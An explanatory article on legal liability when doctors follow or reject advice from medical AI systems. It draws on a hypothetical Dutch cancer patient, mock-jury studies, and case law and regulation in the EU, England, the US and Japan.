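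Courts decide whether a doctor breached the duty of care by asking what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances. Expert witnesses from the same specialty usually tell the court what this standard of care required. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, explain that American courts traditionally judge physicians by custom, meaning the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have. Courts in some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision (the *Bolam* test), and since the later case of *Bolitho*, that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. The Dutch Civil Code requires clinicians to follow their profession's standard.

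Each of these tests compares the doctor with others who practice in the same system, with similar patients and resources. A national guideline is strong evidence of what those doctors do, but it isn't the standard itself. A doctor may have a good reason to depart from the guideline, and may also be negligent while following it, for example by overlooking an allergy.

### The liability grid, applied to a Dutch patient

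*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines how American law would treat a doctor who gets advice from an AI system. Its eight scenarios cover every combination of whether the advice matches the standard of care, whether it is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. The paper's example is a chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer, but the scenarios apply to any choice between a standard and a nonstandard treatment.

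Mr. de Vries is an invented patient who matches the 75-year-old with stage II colon cancer and kidney disease from the test by Keikes and colleagues. The Dutch guideline recommends surveillance for him, while Watson for Oncology recommends chemotherapy with fluorouracil. Under the table's assumptions, one of these options is better for him and the other harms him.

| Row | System's advice | Better for him | What the doctor does | Harm | Doctor liable? |
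|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surveillance | Surveillance | Follows | No | No |
| 2 | Surveillance | Surveillance | Rejects, gives chemotherapy | Yes | Probably |
| 3 | Surveillance | Chemotherapy | Follows | Yes | Probably not |
| 4 | Surveillance | Chemotherapy | Rejects, gives chemotherapy | No | No |
| 5 | Chemotherapy | Chemotherapy | Follows | No | No |
| 6 | Chemotherapy | Chemotherapy | Rejects, chooses surveillance | Yes | Probably not |
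| 7 | Chemotherapy | Surveillance | Follows | Yes | Probably |
| 8 | Chemotherapy | Surveillance | Rejects, chooses surveillance | No | No |

In row 7, the Dutch case, the doctor gives fluorouracil. The drug suppresses Mr. de Vries's white blood cells, and he nearly dies of an infection that he would not have had under surveillance. The doctor is probably liable, because competent Dutch oncologists would not have given him the drug.

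The system's advice doesn't affect liability in any row of the grid. In rows 2 and 7, the system gives opposite advice, but the doctor gives the same nonstandard treatment and is probably liable both times. In row 6, the doctor rejects correct advice but is probably not liable, because surveillance is standard. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues, who concluded that the safest way to use medical AI was "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". They saw this as a loss, since a system that only confirms what doctors already do can't improve care.

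For an imported system, the same incentive also protects patients. A doctor who keeps to the Dutch guideline will miss any advice that improves on it, but will also avoid advice unsuitable for Dutch patients.

Liability also depends on where the doctor works. If Mr. de Vries were a patient in New York, his doctor could point to the American guideline, which allows fluorouracil alone. The doctor would probably not be liable, even though the advice and the infection were the same. A developer that checks its system only against American practice could therefore miss much of the legal risk to doctors abroad.

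### Proving that the breach caused the harm

In most negligence claims, the patient must show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. For Mr. de Vries this is fairly easy, because he would not have had the drug's side effects without the drug. It is much harder for a patient who should have had chemotherapy but didn't.

Suppose the cancer returns in 20 of 100 such patients without chemotherapy and in 16 of 100 with it. If a doctor negligently withholds chemotherapy and the cancer returns, the chance that the drug would have prevented this is 4 in 20, or 20 percent. An English court would normally reject the claim, since 20 percent does not meet the standard of "more likely than not". A Dutch court can award compensation for the lost chance, here about a fifth of the loss.

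Doctors therefore face more legal risk from giving an unnecessary treatment than from withholding one that helps only a few patients. All the chemotherapy that Keikes and colleagues flagged in Watson for Oncology's advice was unnecessary treatment.

AI can make causation harder to prove. A patient who claims that the doctor misused a system may have to show what proper use would have produced, which is difficult if the vendor has since changed the system. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that English courts can view a patient's evidence generously when the defendant's own breach of duty made the claim hard to prove. This might help the patient if the developer breached a duty to log the system's inputs, or the doctor breached a duty to record why an output seemed reliable. Experts could also rerun the patient's data through the old version of the system,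 if it still exists.

### Why following foreign advice can breach the standard

The court will ask whether competent oncologists in the Netherlands would have given Mr. de Vries the drug. If they would not, his doctor needs a medical reason for departing from their practice, and a green label on a screen is not a medical reason. The doctor might say that the advice came from specialists at one of the world's leading cancer hospitals, but this only explains why the doctor trusted it.

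The fullest guidance on this point is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues prepared for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice. The taskforce published it on July 7, 2026. The statement doesn't bind courts, but the taskforce says judges have directly adopted its earlier statements on other technologies, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*.

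Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the taskforce's statement to clinical negligence. Reasonable care depends on the profession, the task and the situation. Professionals who don't understand a tool well enough or don't oversee its output risk being found negligent. The law firm advises clinicians to record why they used a chatbot, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient, and why they agreed with it.

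This requirement is hard to meet with a closed system. Keikes and colleagues note that the Dutch program Oncoguide does not take a patient's age into account, and that its users know this and compensate. Users of Watson for Oncology could not tell whether it did. A doctor in that position can still check the recommendation against the national guideline, and a court may well expect at least that.

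The doctor's best defense is that the American guideline represents a responsible body of opinion. The evidence on fluorouracil is the same in the United States and the Netherlands, and many capable American oncologists would accept the treatment. An English court might find this persuasive. But Dutch specialists knew the same evidence when they wrote their guideline and advised against the treatment, so the doctor would need an expert who could explain why the American view was reasonable for a Dutch patient with kidney disease.

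*Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (2026) explains that physicians in Europe may choose their methods freely but must meet the standard of their specialty and tell the patient in detail about the risks of an unfamiliar method. A doctor who found the American evidence convincing could discuss both options with Mr. de Vries, explain that the Dutch guideline advises surveillance, and let him decide. The prescription would be much easier to defend after that conversation than if the doctor had simply accepted the AI's recommendation.

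In the grid, a doctor who rejects advice is not liable as long as they give standard care, but the grid covers only a choice between treatments. An alert can also flag a fact the doctor has missed, such as kidney disease or an abnormal heart rate. A competent doctor would look into it, so ignoring such an alert could be negligent even where nobody expects doctors to use AI.

### If using AI becomes standard

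The standard of care changes as doctors' practice changes. Price and colleagues expected that relying on AI would become a defense well before rejecting its advice became negligent, according to HealthExec. American law often protects doctors who follow a practice accepted by a respectable minority of their profession. Once some respected oncologists routinely follow a system, others can cite them in defense of doing the same. Doctors who work without the system would still be protected as long as a respectable minority of their colleagues also worked without it.

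Row 7 of the grid would therefore change before row 6. A doctor who followed wrong advice would gain a defense some time before a doctor who rejected correct advice faced liability.

The English statement goes further, saying that failing to use AI could already be negligent, for example when a radiologist doesn't use a system that is effective at finding tumors. Clyde & Co think the radiologist could face criticism, especially if that decision did not withstand logical analysis, but expect the *Bolam* test to remain central. A duty to consult a system would be much easier to justify than a duty to obey it. The radiologist would have to look at the marked areas of a scan but could still conclude that they were harmless.

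Such a duty would also have to be specific to a task and a place. Evidence that a program finds tumors on scans doesn't support a duty to follow its treatment advice, and evidence from American hospitals doesn't show that Dutch doctors should use it. But if Dutch hospitals widely adopted a foreign system, its advice could slowly become the Dutch standard of care, even if no one had tested it against outcomes in Dutch patients.

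Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau have warned that if rejecting AI advice brings liability, doctors will defer to it and gradually lose their own skill. Few doctors will then be able to notice when patients or treatments change and the system's advice gets worse. The protection for minority practice makes this less likely in the short term, but that protection would weaken as fewer doctors practiced without AI.

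### The hospital that chose the system

Hospitals are usually liable for the negligence of the doctors they employ. But many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, and to hold the hospital liable for their negligence, the patient may have to show that it presented the doctor as its own. The Dutch Civil Code avoids this problem by making the hospital jointly liable for treatment on its premises, even if the patient's contract is with the doctor.

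In England, an NHS trust's duty to its patients is non-delegable, so the trust can't pass it on to a supplier. Mandagere gives the taskforce's example of a trust that buys a diagnostic tool and tries to blame the developer for a defect. The defense fails because diagnosis is part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide. The trust can then try to recover the damages from the developer.

Hospitals can also be negligent in their own choices. American courts expect hospitals to check doctors' competence before appointing them and periodically afterward, and a patient could argue that hospitals owe a similar duty when they buy software. Courts are much less likely to expect a hospital to supervise every recommendation as the system gives it.

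The effort a precaution takes affects whether it is reasonable to expect it, and testing a system against a local guideline need not take much. At the speed Keikes and colleagues reached with practice, typing in all their test patients would take about one working day. Writing the cases and analyzing the answers takes longer, but hospitals could share that work. A hospital would struggle to justify skipping such a test for a system that advises on chemotherapy.

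Courts often judge a hospital by what other hospitals do, so if few hospitals test these systems, failing to test will look normal. Most of the DeepSeek announcements by leading Chinese hospitals, for example, mentioned no testing. An American court that relied on custom might excuse a hospital for not testing if most others hadn't either, while an English court could find that the common practice did not withstand logical analysis.

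Test results could help patients sue a hospital, but not having tested is a weak defense, because a court can ask what the hospital should have known. If the hospital had found the same conflicts with the Dutch guideline as Keikes and colleagues did, and had introduced the system without warning its oncologists, Mr. de Vries's lawyer would use the results. The hospital could protect itself and its patients by acting on them, for example by turning off the advice for stage II colon cancer.

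The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a framework in October 2026 for AI agents that perform clinical functions. The AMA asks providers to check how well a system fits their patients before they use it and regularly afterward, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The framework isn't binding, but courts often consider professional guidance, so hospitals that ignore it may find it harder to defend themselves.

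### The developer that built it

A patient can sue a developer in negligence for failing to take reasonable care, or under product liability law. A product liability claim often requires no proof of fault, but the patient must show that a defect in the product caused the injury. The defect may be in the design or the warnings. Mr. de Vries could argue that the developer of a system sold to Dutch hospitals should take account of Dutch guidelines, or at least disclose whose practice the recommendations reflect.

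The developer would reply that the advice was acceptable under the American guideline and that a trained doctor made the decision. American courts have often accepted the second point, treating such software as a service that informs the doctor rather than a product.

That argument is weaker when the developer has reason to expect doctors to miss the system's mistakes. Mandagere reports that, under English law, the developer of a scan-reading system may owe a duty of care if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect, and harmful. Given the experiments on automation bias, developers would find it difficult to claim that they expected doctors to catch every mistake. IBM's internal slides on unsafe recommendations would also have been strong evidence of what the company knew.

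According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. A claim would be more likely to succeed against the company that turns the model into a medical product, since that company knows who will use the product and for what.

A clear warning shifts legal risk from the developer to the doctor. If the screen had stated that the advice followed New York practice and that users should check their national guideline, Mr. de Vries would have a weaker claim against the developer and a stronger one against his doctor. The warning would still be worth including because it might have prevented the injury. A general statement that the physician makes the final decision gives the doctor nothing specific to check.

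Vendors also use contracts to shift the cost of claims. A license may state that all decisions are the doctor's responsibility, or require the hospital to pay any damages awarded against the vendor (an indemnity). *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) notes that contracts can divide tasks such as updates, incident reports and access to logs, but can't remove duties imposed by law. Mr. de Vries didn't sign the hospital's contract with the vendor, so it should not prevent him from suing, though it may determine who finally pays. Clyde & Co advise hospitals to negotiate an indemnity in their own favor.

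Even a strong claim may be expensive to bring. Capsticks' *AI Arriving?* lists data providers, software developers, integration specialists and suppliers as possible defendants, as well as the doctor and hospital. The patient may need medical and technical experts, and the companies may resist disclosing how the system works.

### Statutes and regulation in December 2026

The largest change is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It expressly includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users.

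Several provisions matter for imported systems:

- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative.
- A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.
- A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses.
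- A contract can't exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

Under the reform, the patient must still prove defect, damage and causation. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link, but the patient must first show that the defect or link is likely, and the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* therefore overstates the change when it describes the reform as removing the need to prove a specific algorithmic defect.

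The directive also creates a risk for hospitals that adapt software themselves, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Adding a local guideline through a setting that the vendor provides should not make a hospital the manufacturer, but retraining a model on its own patients might. A planned EU directive would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims involving AI, such as negligence, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Mr. de Vries's claim against his doctor therefore remains a matter of Dutch law.

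The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems before and during use, addresses two problems with imported systems. Most software that advises on treatment is high-risk under the Act because it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Article 10 requires the training and test data for high-risk systems to take account of the geographical and clinical setting where the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

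These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The 2024 text set August 2, 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2, 2028. Once the duties apply, they will also affect compensation, because the Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume a defect if a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered. A developer whose data did not account for the Dutch setting could then find it much harder to defend against a claim like Mr. de Vries's. The rule on automation bias may achieve less, since even physicians trained in AI did worse when given flawed advice.

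English law has no comparable provision for software. Clyde & Co explain that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't easily cover software sold separately from a physical product. A scanner with built-in AI might count as a product, while a chatbot probably would not. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, plans to review the definition of a product.

In the United States, federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images, must advise health professionals, and must let them review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Watson for Oncology would have had difficulty meeting the last condition, because the articles attached to its recommendations did not always support them. In January 2026 guidance, the FDA relaxed its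 approach to software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

Full FDA premarket approval protects a manufacturer from many claims under state law. Most AI devices have instead gone through a quicker process based on similarity to an existing device, and that process generally gives no such protection.

The federal rule against health care discrimination under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also covers clinical algorithms. The AMA notes that the final version requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm. The rule could apply to a system that works worse for patients of one race or national origin, such as a system trained on drug trials in mostly European patients. It would do little about a system that gives everyone in a hospital equally unsuitable advice.

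*Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues, 2026) describes the position in Japan. Since a health ministry notice in 2018, AI has counted as a tool, and the physician has final responsibility for the diagnosis. A hospital can be liable for its employees under the Civil Code, and several parties may each owe the patient full damages. Product liability generally doesn't cover software supplied online. But vendors probably have a duty to explain their systems' limits and risks, and Ueda and colleagues think a clause leaving the final judgment to the physician may not be enough. They suggest that vendors also supply accuracy figures and a procedure for when physician and system disagree.

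| Place | Does strict product liability cover stand-alone software? |
|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, for products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026 |
| England and Wales | Probably not |
| United States | Courts have usually been reluctant |
| Japan | Generally not, if the vendor supplies it online |

Mr. de Vries would therefore have his best claim against a developer if his hospital used a system released in the EU after that date. In the other three places, he would mostly depend on proving that someone was careless.

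### The dispute over reform

The Medical Protection Society, a British organization that defends doctors against claims, called for new legislation in June 2026. It warned that doctors could face a negligence claim if they reject good advice, and could become a "liability sink" if they follow bad advice (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). The term means that doctors absorb the blame for a system they barely control or understand. Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) had already used it in a British medical journal.

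Doctors who reject the advice face little legal risk at present, because a doctor who gives standard care is usually protected. That risk will grow if using AI becomes standard. The legal risk from following bad advice is more immediate, particularly in a hospital that expects doctors to use the system but hasn't tested it. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 report that the body handling claims against England's NHS had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

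But doctors aren't always liable. Clyde & Co consider a case in which a doctor reasonably relies on an AI system and its output is wrong. The claim against the doctor fails because the doctor wasn't negligent. If English product liability law doesn't cover the software and nobody can prove that the developer or hospital was negligent, the patient receives no compensation.

The society's main proposal is a law that clearly classifies AI systems as products, which would help close that gap. Sarah Townley, its deputy medical director, told the New Law Journal that without such a law, patients may sue the users of AI by default, with taxpayers paying for claims against the NHS. The proposal would bring English law closer to the EU directive and help patients as well as doctors.

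On November 9, 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy calling for laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants protection for physicians when a tool they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals and insurers that require the use of a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors.

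The AMA argues that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm. A physician can't retrain a model and may be unable to tell that it has used incomplete laboratory results. It is also reasonable to hold hospitals responsible for the tools they impose, because they choose the product and can test it.

A law that protects physicians whether they follow or reject the advice is harder to defend. Doctors would have less legal reason to check the advice, and that check is the main safeguard for decision-support systems. Mr. de Vries could also be left without compensation, because his doctor might have used the system exactly as intended, while the developer could argue that advice in line with the American guideline was not defective. A narrower law could protect physicians only when they had checked the advice against the local guideline or could not reasonably have discovered the error.

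The other groups in the debate also tend to favor rules that put the burden on others. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

The taskforce sees no need for a special liability regime, because courts can adapt existing law case by case. Phillips similarly argues for negligence, which lets a court examine everyone's conduct and divide the blame, for example between a hospital that deployed a system carelessly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its accuracy. Under a rule that always blamed the manufacturer, the hospital would escape liability.

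Phillips also acknowledges this approach's main weakness, that nobody can yet predict the results. Doctors, hospitals and developers don't know what standard a court will apply, and it may take years of expensive cases to find out. This uncertainty also affects which systems hospitals use. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a World Health Organization survey in which legal uncertainty was the leading barrier to medical AI in Europe, and only four countries reported having liability standards for its errors.

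Negligence and strict liability can work together, as they will in the EU. A patient can sue the developer over a defective product and the doctor or hospital for carelessness, and the court can still examine what each of them did. Combining the two answers Phillips's objection to blaming only the manufacturer and lets patients seek compensation when no one was careless. Courts will still have to decide whether advice that is sound in one country but unsuitable in another is a defect.

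Ueda and colleagues suggest going further, with a fund or compulsory insurance that would pay injured patients quickly without proof of negligence, leaving the parties to settle afterward who should bear the cost. They combine this with an independent body to investigate accidents and near misses, similar to proposals for self-driving cars. Such a body could notice that several hospitals had received the same unsuitable recommendation, which separate lawsuits might never reveal, especially if they were settled privately.

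## Mock juries and court cases

Price and colleagues' legal analysis suggests that a doctor's liability depends only on the standard of care, in which case the AI's advice should make little difference. In the United States, however, lay jurors often decide whether a doctor met that standard. Researchers have run online experiments to study how laypeople judge doctors who used AI. Each participant reads a short account of a malpractice case and judges the doctor. The researchers vary a detail, such as the AI's advice, between groups.

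### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. It had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Participants read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a CT scan. In one case, the abnormality was a brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible brain damage, and in the other, it was a lung cancer that killed the patient. In some versions the AI had flagged the abnormality, and in others it had also missed it.

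*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed, 72.9 percent of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7 percent in the lung-cancer case. Both figures were higher than when the AI had also missed it. Bernstein thinks that missing something the AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

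The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but it's reasonable for jurors to treat a flag from the AI as a warning that called for a closer look. A missed cancer is easier for the radiologist to defend when the AI missed it too than when the AI flagged it. If a model transfers badly and misses many cancers in a new population, radiologists who miss the same cancers may look better to a jury because the model also failed.

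Fewer participants sided against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Without the error rate, a jury sees only the one alert that proved correct. When a condition is rare, most alerts can be false even if the model is accurate, so a radiologist who dismisses one will usually be right. Dismissing an alert is much harder to justify when the condition is common.

The error rate therefore has to come from the hospital where the radiologist works. A rate from the place where the developer built the model could make an unreliable alert look trustworthy. A hospital that never tested the system on its own patients would have no local rate to offer in its doctor's defense.

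### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and colleagues used the brain-bleed case again in a March 2026 study in *Nature Health*. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, all 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan and that the radiologist had missed the bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's output and again afterward.

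Nearly 75 percent of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had done one reading, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had done two. The first figure is close to the 72.9 percent in the earlier experiment, which suggests that the earlier result was not due to chance. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference between one reading and two could be from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

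The versions differ both in the number of readings and in whether the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so the study can't show which difference influenced the participants. A hospital would want to know, because a quick second look costs less than two full readings. AJMC (2026) adds that a second reading might not protect a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality too.

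More than half of the participants still blamed the radiologist who read the scan twice and missed the bleed both times. The study shows that a second reading can make a mistake look more careful, but it doesn't show whether a second reading would prevent mistakes.

### When the doctor follows wrong advice

Tobia and colleagues' experiment comes closer to the problem of a doctor who defers to a bad system. They used Price and colleagues' example of a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment always harmed the patient, so the AI was wrong in exactly the cases where the doctor followed it.

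In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues asked American adults to rate, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians represent the independent medical experts whom German courts usually appoint and whose opinions often decide the case.

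| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed (AI wrong) | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected (AI right) | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, followed (AI wrong) | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected (AI right) | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper misprints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07.)

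The third row resembles the case of Mr. de Vries, whose doctor followed nonstandard advice. The legal analysis favors a doctor who rejects such advice and keeps to standard care, but the Americans in 2020 tended to rate the doctor who followed it as more reasonable. The three later samples showed no clear difference.

Tobia and colleagues conclude that people consider both whether the care was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI. Both considerations favor following the AI when it recommends the standard dose, but they conflict when it recommends an unusual one. Giving weight to the AI's advice shows more trust in AI than opinion polls would suggest. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, notes in Stanford HAI's *Who’s at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) that six in ten Americans are uncomfortable with AI in health care.

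Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the pattern is similar, but the effect is much smaller. The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. The wording of the question had changed slightly, and attitudes to AI may have changed too. They also report that people judged following and rejecting unusual advice as "equivalent", but their criterion was fairly loose. They had decided in advance to count two ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points in the American sample.

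The German physicians judged following the unusual advice no worse than following the standard advice, even though the unusual dose was five times as high. If court experts thought the same way, Mr. de Vries's doctor would face less legal risk than the legal analysis suggests. But these physicians came from four academic hospitals, and many may have had no experience as court experts. A court expert would also study the patient's record and the relevant guideline before giving an opinion.

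### Advice from a system trained elsewhere

In these experiments, the researchers did not tell participants that the AI had learned from patients or doctors in another country. Tobia and colleagues told them that the system had all the relevant regulatory approvals, and both teams presented it as a tool the hospital used routinely. Mr. de Vries's lawyer would instead describe the AI in his case as a system that reflected New York practice and that nobody had checked against the Dutch guideline.

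That description could make people much less forgiving of a doctor who followed the advice. It could also lead them to blame the hospital or developer, but the experiments asked only about the doctor. Bettelheim mentions a 2025 article in which Johns Hopkins researchers noted that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The doctor might therefore still get most of the blame for a system the hospital chose.

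Researchers could test this by adapting the chemotherapy experiment. Half of the participants who read about wrong advice would also learn that the system came from abroad and that the hospital had not tested it locally. Participants would then divide responsibility among the doctor, hospital and developer. A Dutch or English version should recruit judges or medical experts, since courts there decide negligence claims without a jury.

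### From individual opinions to verdicts

Online participants read about a page of text, while real jurors hear witnesses for days and then have to agree on a verdict. Tobia and colleagues point out that in a trial each side would normally call an expert, one who favored following the AI's advice and one who didn't. Attention is also a problem, since 693 of the 2,060 people who finished their survey failed questions that checked whether they had understood the case. The researchers excluded these people, which a court can't do as easily with confused jurors, though the results were similar with them included.

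Group decisions can also greatly magnify differences in individual opinion. Suppose we draw juries of 12 at random from the people in the *Nature Health* study. If 75 percent of individuals side with the patient, about 95 percent of juries will start with a majority for the patient. If 53 percent do, only about 47 percent of juries will. If juries usually reach the verdict their initial majority favored, reading the scan twice could affect verdicts much more than the 22-point difference suggests. But expert testimony could just as easily shift everyone's opinion and make the second reading irrelevant.

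All these experiments also start with an injured patient. A doctor deciding what to do faces a different risk:

risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of being found liable if harm occurs

The mock-jury experiments measure how often juries find against a doctor after a patient is harmed, but not how often patients are harmed, so they don't show that following the AI is legally safer overall. Suppose a doctor thinks the AI's advice is wrong. Following it would harm 20 of 100 such patients, and juries would find against the doctor in 30 percent of those cases. Rejecting it would harm 5 of 100, and juries would find against the doctor in 60 percent. If every injured patient sued, the doctor would lose six cases by following the advice and three by rejecting it.

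### Deference and extra tests

Doctors may not do this calculation, and are more likely to remember that an ignored alert will be in the record if the patient sues. Grayson Baird, who worked on the *Nature Health* study, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who sees nothing on a flagged scan can reduce that risk by ordering another scan. Bernstein worries that this defensive medicine will raise costs and make patients anxious.

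The burden depends on how well the system suits the population. Where the condition is rare, following up every alert can mean testing several healthy people for each ill one. A badly chosen threshold makes this worse. At the vendor's original threshold, radiologists in the British mammography program who were afraid to override the AI would have sent almost half of the women for further tests.

Telling jurors about the AI's error rate could weaken this incentive, because a doctor could then show that most alerts like the one in dispute were false. Reading each scan before seeing the AI's output might also help, but radiologists may not have time to read every scan twice.

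For treatment advice, there is often no extra test that would settle the matter, so deferring to the AI means giving the drug. The experiments suggest that American doctors have a good reason to follow advice that matches standard care, but that juries would give them no strong reason to accept or reject unusual advice. Fear of a jury is therefore a poor safeguard against unsuitable foreign advice.

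### What courts have decided

Real verdicts would be better evidence than mock juries, but few exist. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 American court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software. Some of the 51 were not medical cases.

Several of the medical cases concern software that manages care but doesn't recommend it. In the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), a physician used Cerner's software to order continuous monitoring of a patient's blood oxygen, but the patient didn't get the monitoring and suffered brain damage. His grandmother sued Cerner, alleging that it had designed the software negligently and failed to warn users of its defects. Mello and Guha report that the court upheld the claim about a defective user interface.

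Other cases involve software built into devices. In one, a mistake in reprogramming an infusion pump gave a patient a lethal dose of morphine, and the lawsuit named physicians, a technician and a clinic.

The case most like those in the experiments is a lawsuit over the death of Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old from Alabama. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and in August 2015 Sampson went to a local clinic to find out whether he had inherited it. The clinic used a screening program licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff performed the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labeled each result normal or abnormal, according to the court's opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (reproduced by Justia).

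The software labeled Sampson's heart ultrasound normal. One of the clinic's doctors reviewed the report, but later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. Sampson's mother said a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He collapsed and died 17 days later, and an autopsy found a congenital heart condition.

In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors because nobody had properly presented those claims to the lower court for a decision. The court did not decide whether relying on the software was negligent, so the case is weak authority for either side. The ruling was narrower than Mello and Guha's description, in which the case went forward on the allegation that the doctors should have questioned the software's result or reached the right answer on their own.

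The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise, partly because its license left the final decision to the physicians, according to Mello and Guha. But the court allowed a fraud claim to continue because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on what HeartWise said about its program. In its brochure, HeartWise promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". A developer whose license helps defeat a negligence claim can therefore still face a fraud claim over its advertising. IBM could have faced a similar problem if a patient had relied on its marketing of Watson for Oncology.

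Sampson's case also involves a mismatch between a system and a patient, but in purpose rather than country. HeartWise called its product a screening program and said it was not meant for diagnosis, but Sampson's family went to the clinic to find out whether he had a particular inherited disease.

Mello and Guha found that patients often lose because they can't identify a specific design defect. Showing that the software gave a wrong answer isn't enough, and an opaque model makes it hard to show how the error arose. Mello therefore expects that a poor, opaque model may lead to fewer lawsuits than a better model that is easy to understand. By that logic, a patient's lawyer would have traced an error more easily in Oncoguide, the Dutch program with visible decision trees, than in Watson.

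Differences between populations can also protect doctors from liability. Mello and Guha explain that a model may work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, which makes it hard to prove that a physician should have known the output was unreliable for a particular patient. This would be much easier to prove if a local test had found the problem and the hospital had told its doctors about it.

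### Lawsuits that are still open

The more recent lawsuits have produced no rulings on who is liable. *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim* (Tangermann), which relays a Reuters investigation from February 2026, reports that two American patients have sued Acclarent, the maker of TruDi. This AI-powered system shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Both patients had strokes after injuries to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner says no credible evidence connects the AI to the injuries.

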